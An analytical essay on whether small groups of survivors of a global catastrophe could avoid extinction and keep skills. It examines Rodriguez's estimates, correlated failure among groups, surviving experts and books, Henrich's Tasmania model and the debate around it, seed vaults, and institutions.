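In a 2020 study of whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez cites Ashkenazi Jews as evidence that inbreeding need not wipe out a tiny population. The roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease, cystic fibrosis and several other inherited conditions, but their population still grew by an average of about 1.5 percent a year.

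The founders, however, lived among much larger populations that grew food, made goods and traded with them. Their history therefore shows that people can tolerate a narrow genetic base, but it is little evidence of whether they could survive famine or isolation. The figure of 350 is also an effective size, and the head count may have been several times greater. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same adjustment for other founding groups. Genetic estimates of 70 people for the first settlers of the Americas, and of 170 to 230 women for the Maori settlers of New Zealand, become 700 to 4,600 people if the effective size is a tenth of the head count.

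A much older case would be stronger evidence, but it is disputed. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated from the genomes of 3,154 living people that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. That would be more than 4,000 generations at a population size that conservation biologists consider borderline safe. In reanalyses from 2024 and 2025, Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found that a history without the crash fits the data at least as well, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that the crash is probably a statistical artefact.

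Even a confirmed population bottleneck would be weak evidence about the odds of survival, because only populations that survived one have descendants who can study it. Nobody knows how many human groups of similar size died out.

### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation as a fairly direct result of collapse. She sets aside a second disaster and long stagnation, so her study addresses only the first step, the chance e that the survivors never establish themselves. She considers three cases, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

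| Loss | Survivors at first | Conditions | Survivors she expects in the longer run | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | A pandemic, with buildings and climate unharmed | Tens of millions, if civilization collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear war or an impact, with heavy damage and a long winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
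| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, made worse by biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

(One sentence near the end of her study has "fairly likely" for the last case. It is evidently a slip, since her summary and her conclusion both have "fairly unlikely".)

She gives rough numbers for some of these verdicts. According to one reader's comment, "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent. She adds that the special obstacles of a 99.99 percent loss raise her estimate by only 10 to 20 percent. If she means percentage points, her estimate of the chance of extinction in that case is between 11 and 30 percent, and the 10 percent for e in the invented chain example was slightly optimistic.

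Her estimate rests mainly on the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time that leftover food and goods keep people alive while they learn to produce their own. Its length depends on how many people share the leftovers. Billions of survivors would exhaust them in several months to a year, and she expects most of those survivors to die in fights over what remained, a prediction that readers of the study disputed. For 800,000 people, even if the disaster destroyed 55 percent of all stocks, the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, and the grain would last for centuries.

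Spoilage would therefore end the grace period long before survivors could eat all the stored food. Grain keeps for years in a dry, sealed store but rots in a damp one that nobody tends. Medicines last one to ten years. Rodriguez estimates that petrol keeps for about five years and diesel for ten, although one reader objected that petrol goes bad within three to six months. She puts the grace period at several years to a few decades, which seems reasonable for food if people reach the good stores early and look after them.

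An impact winter would reduce the time survivors had to practice farming while they lived on stored food. Those in the north could be well fed throughout the winter and still be beginners when the stores ran low.

Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers. If a 99.99 percent loss killed people regardless of occupation, 100,000 to 200,000 of the 800,000 survivors would already know how to feed themselves from a small plot with few purchased goods. As evidence on the other side, she cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred fit and well-supplied men died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived comfortably, because they did not know how to hunt there. Survivors of a global disaster would be better placed than Franklin's men, since most could stay in areas that at least some of them knew.

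Rodriguez also estimates the effects of fallout by scaling down an old estimate for a much larger war. She finds that fallout from a war between the United States and Russia might make up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults. That could kill a great many people but would leave most places habitable.

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between a loss of 99.999 percent and one of 99.9999 percent, or between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She assumes that buildings and the climate are intact, so after an impact the threshold would be a higher number of survivors. She also forecasts that after a 99.99 percent loss, natural shocks would cut the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands within decades, which is uncomfortably close to that range.

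However, the tens of thousands who remained after several decades would already have learned to feed themselves, whereas many of 80,000 people alive on the first morning after a disaster would not manage to.

Rodriguez's conclusions are informed guesses, though her calculations are easy to check and most of them hold up. She describes the study as a first step. For the 99.99 percent case, she reports spending about an hour on whether the groups would be too scattered, about an hour on natural shocks, and less than an hour of new work on food. David Denkenberger, whom she cites in support, directs a group that researches food supply after global catastrophes. He commented that he does not expect extinction after a severe loss of sunlight but considers the chance "non-negligible".

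### How far apart the groups would be

Rodriguez takes 100 to 1,000 people as the minimum viable population. By that standard about 830 people, one in ten million of those now alive, would be enough if they lived in the same place. A 99.99 percent loss might instead leave 80,000 bands of ten, none of them viable alone, so humanity's survival would depend on whether the bands met.

If the groups were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, about 135 million square kilometres, the distances would look like this:

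| People per group | Number of groups | Land per group | Distance to the next group | Walk at 25 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80,000 | 1,700 km² | About 40 km | Under 2 days |
| 100 | 8,000 | 17,000 km² | About 130 km | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 800 | 170,000 km² | About 410 km | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1,700,000 km² | About 1,300 km | 52 days |

The smallest groups would most need neighbours, and they would have them close by. Rodriguez compares the area a band of ten would have to search to the English county of Oxfordshire, and the area for a group of 100 to the San Francisco Bay Area. Groups of 1,000 would be weeks apart on foot, but by her standard they would already be viable.

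Survivors would not know which way to walk, and the assumption that they are evenly spread leaves out mountains and oceans. But people would gather at rivers, along roads and in ruined cities, where they would look for supplies. They could light fires on high ground, and some would have working cars or radios for a time. Prisoners of war in the 1940s built radio receivers from razor blades, pencils and scavenged wire. The simulation by Bradshaw and colleagues suggests that groups need not meet often, though it used groups of 130, which are more robust than a band of ten. It seems very likely that at least some groups on each inhabited continent would join up in time.

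### The chance that every group fails

Humanity would die out only if every group did. If there are n groups, and each has a chance q of dying out regardless of what happens to the others, Rodriguez calculates the chance that they all die out as q<sup>n</sup>.

If the 800,000 survivors formed 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, about eight groups would survive on average. The chance that none would survive is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99 percent risk, the chance of extinction is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or 45 percent. Rodriguez thinks 99 percent is far too high for a group of that size and puts the risk at no more than 90 percent, which lowers the chance of extinction to at most about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000 her upper limit is 80 percent, so the chance that all eight would die out is at most 0.8<sup>8</sup>,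 or 17 percent.

Oddly, the largest groups give humanity the worst odds, even though each is safer than a smaller group. Ten independent groups of 10,000, each with a 90 percent chance of failing, would all fail only 35 percent of the time. Yet when the same 100,000 people live together, Rodriguez allows a failure rate of up to 80 percent. Her limits make sense only if people who live together face many of the same risks, because they depend on one harvest and one water supply and are exposed to the same epidemics.

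The result also depends on how long a group has to last. Eight groups of 1,000 would keep humanity going for the moment, but each would be smaller than the size Bradshaw and colleagues considered fairly safe over 100 generations. The failure rate q therefore has to cover the whole period until the survivors' numbers grow again.

Vaesen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Neanderthals. If the species had consisted of a hundred isolated bands of 50, and inbreeding had given each band a one-in-ten chance of dying out, the species would have disappeared only if all hundred bands had died out. They conclude that inbreeding alone did not end the Neanderthals. But the Neanderthals did die out, after hundreds of thousands of years in small and scattered populations. Whether the cause was fewer births at low density, the arrival of modern humans or something else, it eventually affected all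 of them, so a widely dispersed species can still share a weakness.

### A cause that reaches every group

Rodriguez says plainly that her calculation understates the danger if the fates of the groups are linked. One can build the link into the formula. Let c be the chance of a correlated failure that destroys every group, whatever its own strengths. If no such failure happens, which has a chance of 1 − c, the groups stand or fall separately as before. The total chance of extinction is then

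**c + (1 − c)q<sup>n</sup>**

| Groups | Chance that each fails | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 people | 99% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 80 of 10,000 people | 90% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 80 of 10,000 people | 99% | 45% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| 8 of 100,000 people | 80% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the chance of extinction is effectively c, the chance of a shared cause. Even if c is only 1 in 100, a shared cause is about thirty times as likely to bring about extinction as the separate failures of 800 groups. Doubling the number of groups to 1,600 would cut the chance that they all fail separately from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 10 million, but it would not change c. Separate failures matter more only when the groups are few and each very likely to die out.

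A shared cause can also be the possibility that the world after the disaster is much harsher than anyone expects. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that conditions are merely terrible, so that each of 800 groups has a 90 percent chance of failing, and a 10 percent chance that they are so bad that each group has a 99.99 percent chance of failing. Extinction is practically impossible in the milder world and has a 92 percent chance in the harsher one, so the overall chance is about 9 percent. Putting the average failure rate of about 91 percent into Rodriguez's formula would wrongly give a chance far below one in a billion, because each possibility has to be worked out separately.

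This is the main weakness of the group calculation. The calculation shows that even someone pessimistic about individual groups should expect humanity to survive, provided they are sure how bad conditions would be. Nobody is sure, since models of a 10 km impact differ by 20 °C or more in the cooling they predict. In the worst of these projections, a good group might have hardly any better chance than a bad one.

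Rodriguez names several problems that survivors would share. A worldwide winter would affect them all, though unequally, and large natural disasters would hit whole regions. The shock and distrust left by the catastrophe might make cooperation harder everywhere. A surviving pathogen, or anything that went looking for survivors, could be a shared threat too.

She argues that c is low because disasters have always been patchy. In 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, they killed more than 3.5 million people, just under 0.2 percent of humanity. She also argues that no disaster or disease has ever come close to ending the species. One reader raised the Toba supereruption, about 74,000 years ago, which some researchers think nearly did, though the theory is contested. This record is reassuring about ordinary droughts, storms and epidemics, which would affect the survivors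 as they affected our ancestors. It is much weaker evidence about the disaster that created the survivors, which by assumption had already killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 on every continent.

### Groups that hide, and groups that crowd together

Rodriguez has two main doubts about her verdict on a 99.99 percent loss. She may have underestimated how frequent and severe shocks would be, and the groups might avoid one another. She also discusses the possibility of the survivors all ending up in one region.

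Avoiding other bands would be a natural response to a pandemic or to months of violence, but it would do the most harm to the smallest bands. The children in an isolated band of ten would soon have nobody to marry but siblings and cousins. By the formula for chance alone, a band with five women also has about a 75 percent chance of dying out even if births outpace deaths. Fear would be a shared cause of bands dying out, since the same memories would keep all the bands apart.

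Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a whole generation, because larger groups can divide up the work and a disease that cannot spread eventually dies out. A strength of her argument is that it requires only a few exceptions. If one band in a hundred were willing to take in strangers, 800 bands of ten would be looking for each other. They would be about 410 km apart instead of 40, and would have to get past many hostile or frightened neighbours. Any one band would struggle to find partners, but 800 would be trying, and a few successes on each continent would be enough to start with.

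Confinement to one region is the more serious worry after an impact or a nuclear war. Rodriguez considers it extremely unlikely because no disaster has the same effect everywhere, so some places would always be better than others. But the more the places differ, the more people will crowd into the good ones. If only one corner of Australia could still grow food, the remaining survivors would all live there, and a single drought, epidemic or war could reach them all. In the formula, n would then be close to 1.

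The coasts and islands that would suffer least in an impact winter are spread around the world. Survivors in Madagascar, Java, New Zealand and Peru would face the same climate disaster, but they would not share a water supply, and the oceans between them would stop most travellers who might spread an epidemic. The oceans would also keep the groups from joining up, which would matter little to an island with several thousand people but could be fatal to one with thirty.

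## What knowledge would survive

A group that feeds itself and raises enough children may still lose most of what people now know how to do. Nobody has measured how much would survive. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated a thousand years of collapse and recovery, and had to assume what share of technology survives a collapse. Their assumptions range from 20 to 90 percent, and they say these figures are not based on observations.

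### How many experts would be left

Suppose that m people have a certain skill and each survives independently with probability s. On average ms of them survive, and the chance that none do is (1 − s)<sup>m</sup>. If 10,000 people have the skill, a 50 percent loss leaves about 5,000 of them, a 90 percent loss about 1,000 and a 99 percent loss about 100. The chance that the skill dies out is negligible in all three cases. A 99.99 percent loss leaves one person on average, and the chance that it leaves none is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 percent.

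Here is the same calculation for some real professions, with rounded headcounts:

| Profession | Worldwide | Left after 90% loss | Left after 99% loss | Left after 99.99% loss | Chance that none is left after 99.99% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 30 million | 3 million | 300,000 | 3,000 | Practically nil |
| Doctors | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 1,300 | Practically nil |
| Eye specialists | 230,000 | 23,000 | 2,300 | 23 | Practically nil |
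| Neurosurgeons | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 | 7 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Nuclear reactor operators | 18,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Any skill with 1,000 holders | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

(The figure for reactor operators is a guess that allows 40 for each of the world's 440 or so reactors.)

A 99.99 percent loss would probably leave someone alive in every large profession, but the survivors would be scattered. If they lived in 800 groups of about 1,000, each group would have 1.6 doctors on average, and one group in five would have none. The seven surviving neurosurgeons would almost certainly all be in different groups, without an operating theatre.

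Many tasks also need several kinds of expert in the same place. If a task needs five skills that one person in 1,000 has today, a group of 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance of including somebody with any particular skill, but only a 10 percent chance of having all five. If a task needs two skills that are each as rare as one person in 100,000, only one group in 10,000 would have both, and the survivors would form only 800 groups.

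The formula assumes that experts live or die independently, which is too optimistic for skills that people practise together. For example, one Dutch company, ASML, builds almost all the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Suppose 10,000 experts work at 100 sites of 100 people each, and everyone at a site lives or dies together. After a 99.99 percent loss, the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of having none rises from 37 to 99 percent. Even a 99 percent loss would wipe out the skill 37 percent of the time.

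Experts may also be more likely to die than other people. A pandemic reaches hospital staff early, and a nuclear war would hit the cities where most specialists live. But if astronomers saw an asteroid coming, governments would have time to move chosen specialists into stocked shelters. A few hundred specialists with complementary knowledge might preserve more of it than thousands of random survivors.

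Rodriguez thinks recovery would be much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died. This comes from a rough draft on recovery that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 as a companion to her study of extinction, and later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. A fifty-year-old surgeon might have twenty years to train a successor, with few instruments and no reliable anaesthetic.

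### What books would preserve

Rodriguez is optimistic that books would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Fire, flood and damp would destroy many collections, but she estimates that 80,000 libraries are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books and microfiche in a dry climate could last for centuries.

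That estimate is generous, because a country with a desert may keep most of its libraries in humid coastal cities. It also applies to nuclear war, and if a 10 km asteroid set fires over most of the planet, libraries far from any battlefield would burn too. But even if one library in a thousand survived, there would be 2,600 of them, several for each group of 1,000 survivors. Finding a library, and having a reason to look for one, would probably be a bigger obstacle than a lack of surviving books.

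Most books printed between about 1850 and the 1980s are on acidic paper, which turns brittle within a century or so. Acid-free paper can last several hundred years in a cool, dry room. Mould and insects can ruin either kind within a few years if the roof leaks. Digital media are much less durable. A hard disk or flash drive may lose its data after some years without power, magnetic tape lasts perhaps 10 to 30 years, and reading any of them takes a working computer. Many recent manuals exist only as files, so survivors might inherit little written information about the technology of the last few decades.

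The most valuable knowledge for people who are barely surviving is easy to write down. A mixture of sugar, salt and clean water keeps people with severe diarrhoea alive. Boiling makes water safe, latrines belong away from wells, and soap can be made from plant oil and wood ash. Life expectancy has risen from about 35 years in 1800 to over 70 today, and Rodriguez attributes many of the gains to simple measures like these. No doctor in 1800 knew that invisible organisms cause disease, and someone who has read this can work out much of the rest.

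Knowledge of farming might matter even more. Rodriguez describes a trap in which people know too little to raise their harvests, so the population stays small and few people have new ideas. Those who do can't risk a field on testing them, because the harvest barely feeds everyone. A book on crop rotation would let survivors try a method they had good reason to trust. Even so, she expects surviving knowledge alone to speed up recovery by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.

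### Skills that are hard to learn from books

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and demonstration. Everyday survival can require a great deal of it, as the cases of lost explorers show. Rodriguez takes several of these cases from *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In one, the men of the Franklin expedition starved where the Inuit lived well, although the expedition's ships carried a library of more than a thousand books.

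Expeditions have also failed in warm places. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people found plenty to eat. The two men ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ground into flour, but they probably did not follow the full preparation, which removes most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. John King, the last man of their party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and eight years later four members of the expedition were still alive. Survivors of a global catastrophe would be better off if they stayed on familiar ground, but after an impact even that ground might be too cold and dark for anything they knew how to grow.

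For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers. The designers had blueprints, test records and powerful computer programs, but they still relied on judgement gained over years of work beside older colleagues, for example about when to trust a program's output. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build their first bomb. The United States took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, even with a detailed description of the American design from its spies, and Britain took five, although British scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers everywhere stopped work for a generation, a later country would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent rather than simply copy it.

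The Soviet Union and Britain did succeed, however. Missing tacit knowledge delayed them, but they had whole industrial economies to make up for it, which a village would not have.

Experts sometimes depend on details of a process that they have never noticed. In the 2000s American engineers tried to restart production of a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank, last made in 1989. Few records remained and nearly all the staff had left. The engineers followed the old process, but the product came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity the material needed, which modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so no manual could have included it.

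Rodriguez worries about Roman concrete because she dates the return of concrete building to 1824, even though builders had the Pantheon and the Colosseum to look at. Her answer is that we have books and the Romans did not, but the Roman architect Vitruvius did write down how to mix lime with volcanic ash and rubble, and monks copied his text through the Middle Ages. A book and standing examples were not enough, possibly because medieval builders had no suitable ash nearby or no use for giant vaults. Modern survivors would have far more copies of far better instructions, but they would still have to want the result and be able to find the ingredients.

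### Henrich's model of skill loss

Skills can also fade over the generations without any further disaster. Henrich (2004) explained how with a short mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, all learners try to copy the most skilled person alive. Most end up less skilled than their teacher because they miss details, but a few end up more skilled through luck or a successful experiment. A large population will probably produce someone who surpasses the teacher, but a small one probably won't, so its skill declines a little each generation.

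Let α be the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β the spread of the learners' results. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Among N people with this spread, the best is on average β ln N above the mean. The next generation copies that person, and its mean ends up α − 0.577β lower. (The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the mean of a Gumbel curve lies slightly above its peak.) From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

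**β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = β(ln N + 0.577) − α**

The skill persists or improves as long as ln N + 0.577 is at least α/β. A high α/β means the skill is hard to copy and learners tend to fall short in the same way. Variety among learners helps because it raises the skill of the best learner, whom the next generation copies.

| People in contact with one another | Highest α/β that persists |
|---|---|
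| 8.3 billion (today) | 23.4 |
| 4.15 billion (50% loss) | 22.7 |
| 830 million (90% loss) | 21.1 |
| 83 million (99% loss) | 18.8 |
| 830,000 (99.99% loss) | 14.2 |
| An isolated group of 1,000 | 7.5 |
| An isolated group of 100 | 5.2 |
| An isolated band of 10 | 2.9 |

A skill with an α/β of 10 would improve among 830,000 people in contact, but in an isolated group of 1,000 it would decline by 2.5β per generation. The decline would not have to end in total loss, because people would shift to simpler versions that are easier to copy until they reached one the group could maintain.

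Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of population size, deaths alone do less harm than one might expect. Killing 9,999 people in 10,000 lowers the threshold by 9.2. If the remaining 830,000 then split into isolated groups of 1,000, it falls by another 6.7, so isolation lowers it about three quarters as much as the deaths do. This logarithmic relationship is specific to this model, though. *Greater than the sum of its parts* presents a simulation in which people also combine existing skills into new ones, and there small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on the number of skills.

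The table makes small groups look better at keeping skills than they are, because N counts only the people who learn a particular skill. A farming village of 1,000 might spare five people to learn metalworking, and five learners can keep up only skills with an α/β below about 2.2. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would work out α and β for real crafts, but nobody has, so we can't say whether grafting fruit trees, for example, is above or below 7.5.

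The model also leaves out books. Its learners can copy only living people, so each generation inherits the mistakes of the last. A good manual would let them go back to the original for whatever part of a skill can be written down. Rodriguez expects survivors to lose mainly tacit knowledge while their numbers are small, and the model supports that expectation.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, which Henrich converts into 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. The Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 km to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

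The Tasmanians' ancestors were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At one cave site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one in layers 7,000 years old to fifteen to one in layers 4,000 years old, and the bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the record at about the same time. Henrich thinks the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lost. Simple stone tools got slightly better, as the model predicts for skills that are easy to copy.

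Henrich disputes the view of some archaeologists that the Tasmanians sensibly gave up tools that were not worth the trouble in their climate. He points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher place and stayed in contact with the mainland. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two isolated islands off northern Australia, lived in a much warmer climate, but their tools for getting food were as simple as the Tasmanians'. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors had surely arrived.

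The Tasmanians lost skills slowly, which is reassuring for survivors of a catastrophe. Bone tools took thousands of years to disappear, and the Tasmanians lived through some 10,000 years of isolation before Europeans arrived. If survivor groups re-established contact within a few generations, the gradual loss Henrich describes would have little time to occur. The sudden loss of specialists on the day of the disaster would probably eliminate far more skills.

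### The dispute over group size

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to Henrich's model in 2006, and Henrich responded the same year in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*. According to Henrich, Read thought that the model covered only the imitation of movements and not knowledge, that learners cannot all find the best person in the population to copy, and that Tasmanian bands were isolated from one another. Henrich said that "skill" in his model had always included knowledge. He argued that letting everyone copy the best person makes skills easier to keep, so a more realistic assumption would make losses more likely. He also pointed out that hunting with dogs spread rapidly across Tasmania and that one kind of stone turned up far from its quarry, so the bands must have been in touch.

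Ten years later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, arguing that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich's own model that includes learning from parents keeps the same threshold, but only because some learners still copy the best person. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues also pointed out that people can make up for the lack of a gifted teacher by practising more, but hungry survivors would have little time for that.

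Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They consider bone points the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough stone. Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes after that, all of which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. If Vaesen and colleagues are right about the bone points, Tasmanians dropped one simple tool, which is poor evidence for a general loss of difficult skills.

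They also counted eight studies that compared population size with the complexity of real societies' tools or culture while allowing for other explanations. Six found no link. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that those studies had used the wrong number, because the theory is about how many people share information. A census of one tribe may miss most of those people if the tribe trades and marries with its neighbours. They added that foragers typically learn from their parents first and switch later if they find somebody better.

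This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost nobody knows how large these networks were. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020), which is sympathetic to the theory, calls the field evidence mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), one of the two studies that did find a link, covers people more like the survivors of a collapse. It compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Vaesen and colleagues suspect that this is only because larger societies have more specialists. But the practical result would be much the same for a village of 1,000 survivors, which could not support many specialists.

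*Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a laboratory experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game over 15 rounds. Tools were more likely to improve and less likely to deteriorate in the larger groups. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. A village needs only one person who makes good nets, so for survivors the best result in a group would matter more than the average.

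Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues found the same advantage with knot-tying and image editing when learners had five people to learn from instead of one. Kempe and Mesoudi found it with jigsaw puzzles in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. By 2020, five experiments had supported the effect of group size.

The most striking result against Henrich's model comes from Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 students build paper planes in chains of eight generations. From the first generation to the last, flight distance rose by 1.21 m when each student saw one earlier plane, rose by 0.22 m when they saw two, and fell by 0.23 m when they saw four. Fay and colleagues suspect that seeing several planes at once overloaded the students' memory. Derex and Mesoudi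 object that the students had to study every plane for the same length of time, whereas learners in Henrich's model choose whom to copy.

These experiments compare groups of at most 16 people over minutes or hours, so they leave open how a thousand isolated people would compare with many thousands in contact over centuries after a catastrophe. Still, the results make it plausible that having several people to learn from protects a skill, provided learners can tell who is good at it. Derex and Mesoudi mention simulations in which movement between small groups protects skills about as well as a larger population does. An occasional visitor who knows how to make steel could therefore help an isolated village a great deal.

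### Books and seeds stored for survivors

Soon after the Second World War, the president of Harvard, James Conant, who had watched the first nuclear test, asked his chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, to consider burying microfilm of the essential printed record around the country. Metcalf planned for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages, in perhaps ten copies. They gave up the idea, partly because the news might cause panic and partly because they expected the libraries of small university towns to survive anyway. Metcalf later helped build up large collections at universities in the Southern Hemisphere, which was probably a better way to prepare for a war in the north than burying film.

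Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* addresses a different difficulty, which is that a library of a million books is hard to use if nobody knows where to begin. Dartnell sets out in one volume how to get from scavenging back to farming, soap, lime, glass, acids and electricity, and in what order. A simple wood-fired kiln, for instance, makes the bricks for a better kiln. The book starts from a pandemic that leaves buildings and materials intact, so after an impact its readers would have less to scavenge. (Dartnell also supervised Rodriguez's work, and her optimism about books is not independent of his.)

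The best evidence that readers can rebuild a craft from print comes from hobbyists. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and wrote a seven-book series on how to do it. Many people have since done the same. But they had all grown up among machines, knew what a lathe was for and could buy a missing bolt. A reader born eighty years after a collapse would have none of these advantages.

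Scholars in twelfth-century Europe learned geometry from Euclid and astronomy from Ptolemy through translations from Arabic, more than a thousand years after Euclid wrote. They could do so because an unbroken line of people had taught one another to read and translate. Egypt's priests had no successors, and nobody could read hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years, until scholars had an inscription with the same text in Greek. Languages also change, and most English speakers today would have to learn the English of a thousand years ago as a foreign language. An archive would therefore be most useful in the first few generations, while someone was still teaching children to read its language.

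Researchers have put much more work into making records last than into making them understandable to people who have little technology and whose language has changed. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment of giving people without technical training a manual and a heap of wreckage to see how far they get.

Rodriguez suggests that if survivors lost farming altogether, they could take old crop varieties from one of the world's many seed vaults. Old varieties matter because the offspring of many modern hybrids grow unevenly and yield less. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault has the largest collection of backup seeds, with more than a million samples stored inside a frozen mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. After the civil war in Syria cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew the backups they had stored in Svalbard in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and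 Morocco.

Those researchers had aircraft, catalogues and trained staff. Survivors would do better with a seed bank on their own continent, or with grain from a farmer who had always saved seed. Vault samples also usually contain only about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yielded 40 more, a village of 1,000 would need about four harvests to grow enough seed for its fields from one packet, and would have to eat other food in the meantime.

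## What institutions would survive, and the danger of conflict

A village with seed and the skill to plant it still needs to be fairly sure that nobody will take the crop. People get that assurance from institutions, the lasting arrangements that let strangers cooperate, such as states, courts, markets, armies and schools.

City dwellers eat because farmers they have never met sell grain to a mill, drivers deliver the flour and engineers keep the ovens supplied with power. They all turn up for work because they expect their wages to buy something. If workers at an undamaged power station believe the shops will be empty next week, they may stay home and the station can stop.

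Agreements also need someone to enforce them. A hungry family with a sack of seed grain can eat it today or plant it and wait several months. Planting makes sense only if they expect to keep most of the harvest, so they need a court, a militia or at least neighbours who will stand up to thieves. Training takes even longer, because an apprentice eats for years before producing much, and a school, guild or army has to collect food from others to feed its trainees.

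### One country at each level of loss

The United Kingdom has about 69 million people. If deaths fell evenly across the population, these are the numbers that would remain, using rounded headcounts:

| Group | Today | After 50% loss | After 90% loss | After 99% loss | After 99.99% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 69 million | 34.5 million | 6.9 million | 690,000 | 6,900 |
| Farm workers | 460,000 | 230,000 | 46,000 | 4,600 | 46 |
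| Lorry drivers | 300,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Police officers | 170,000 | 85,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 | 17 |
| Full-time armed forces | 140,000 | 70,000 | 14,000 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Members of Parliament | 650 | 325 | 65 | 6 or 7 | Probably none |

With 6.9 million people, Britain would be about as populous as it was in the early eighteenth century, when it had a parliament, a navy and a central bank. With 690,000, it would have about as many people as Luxembourg, which has a full set of ministries and courts but imports most of its energy. The 6,900 survivors of a 99.99 percent loss would have about 35 square kilometres each. They might have village councils but could not run a state.

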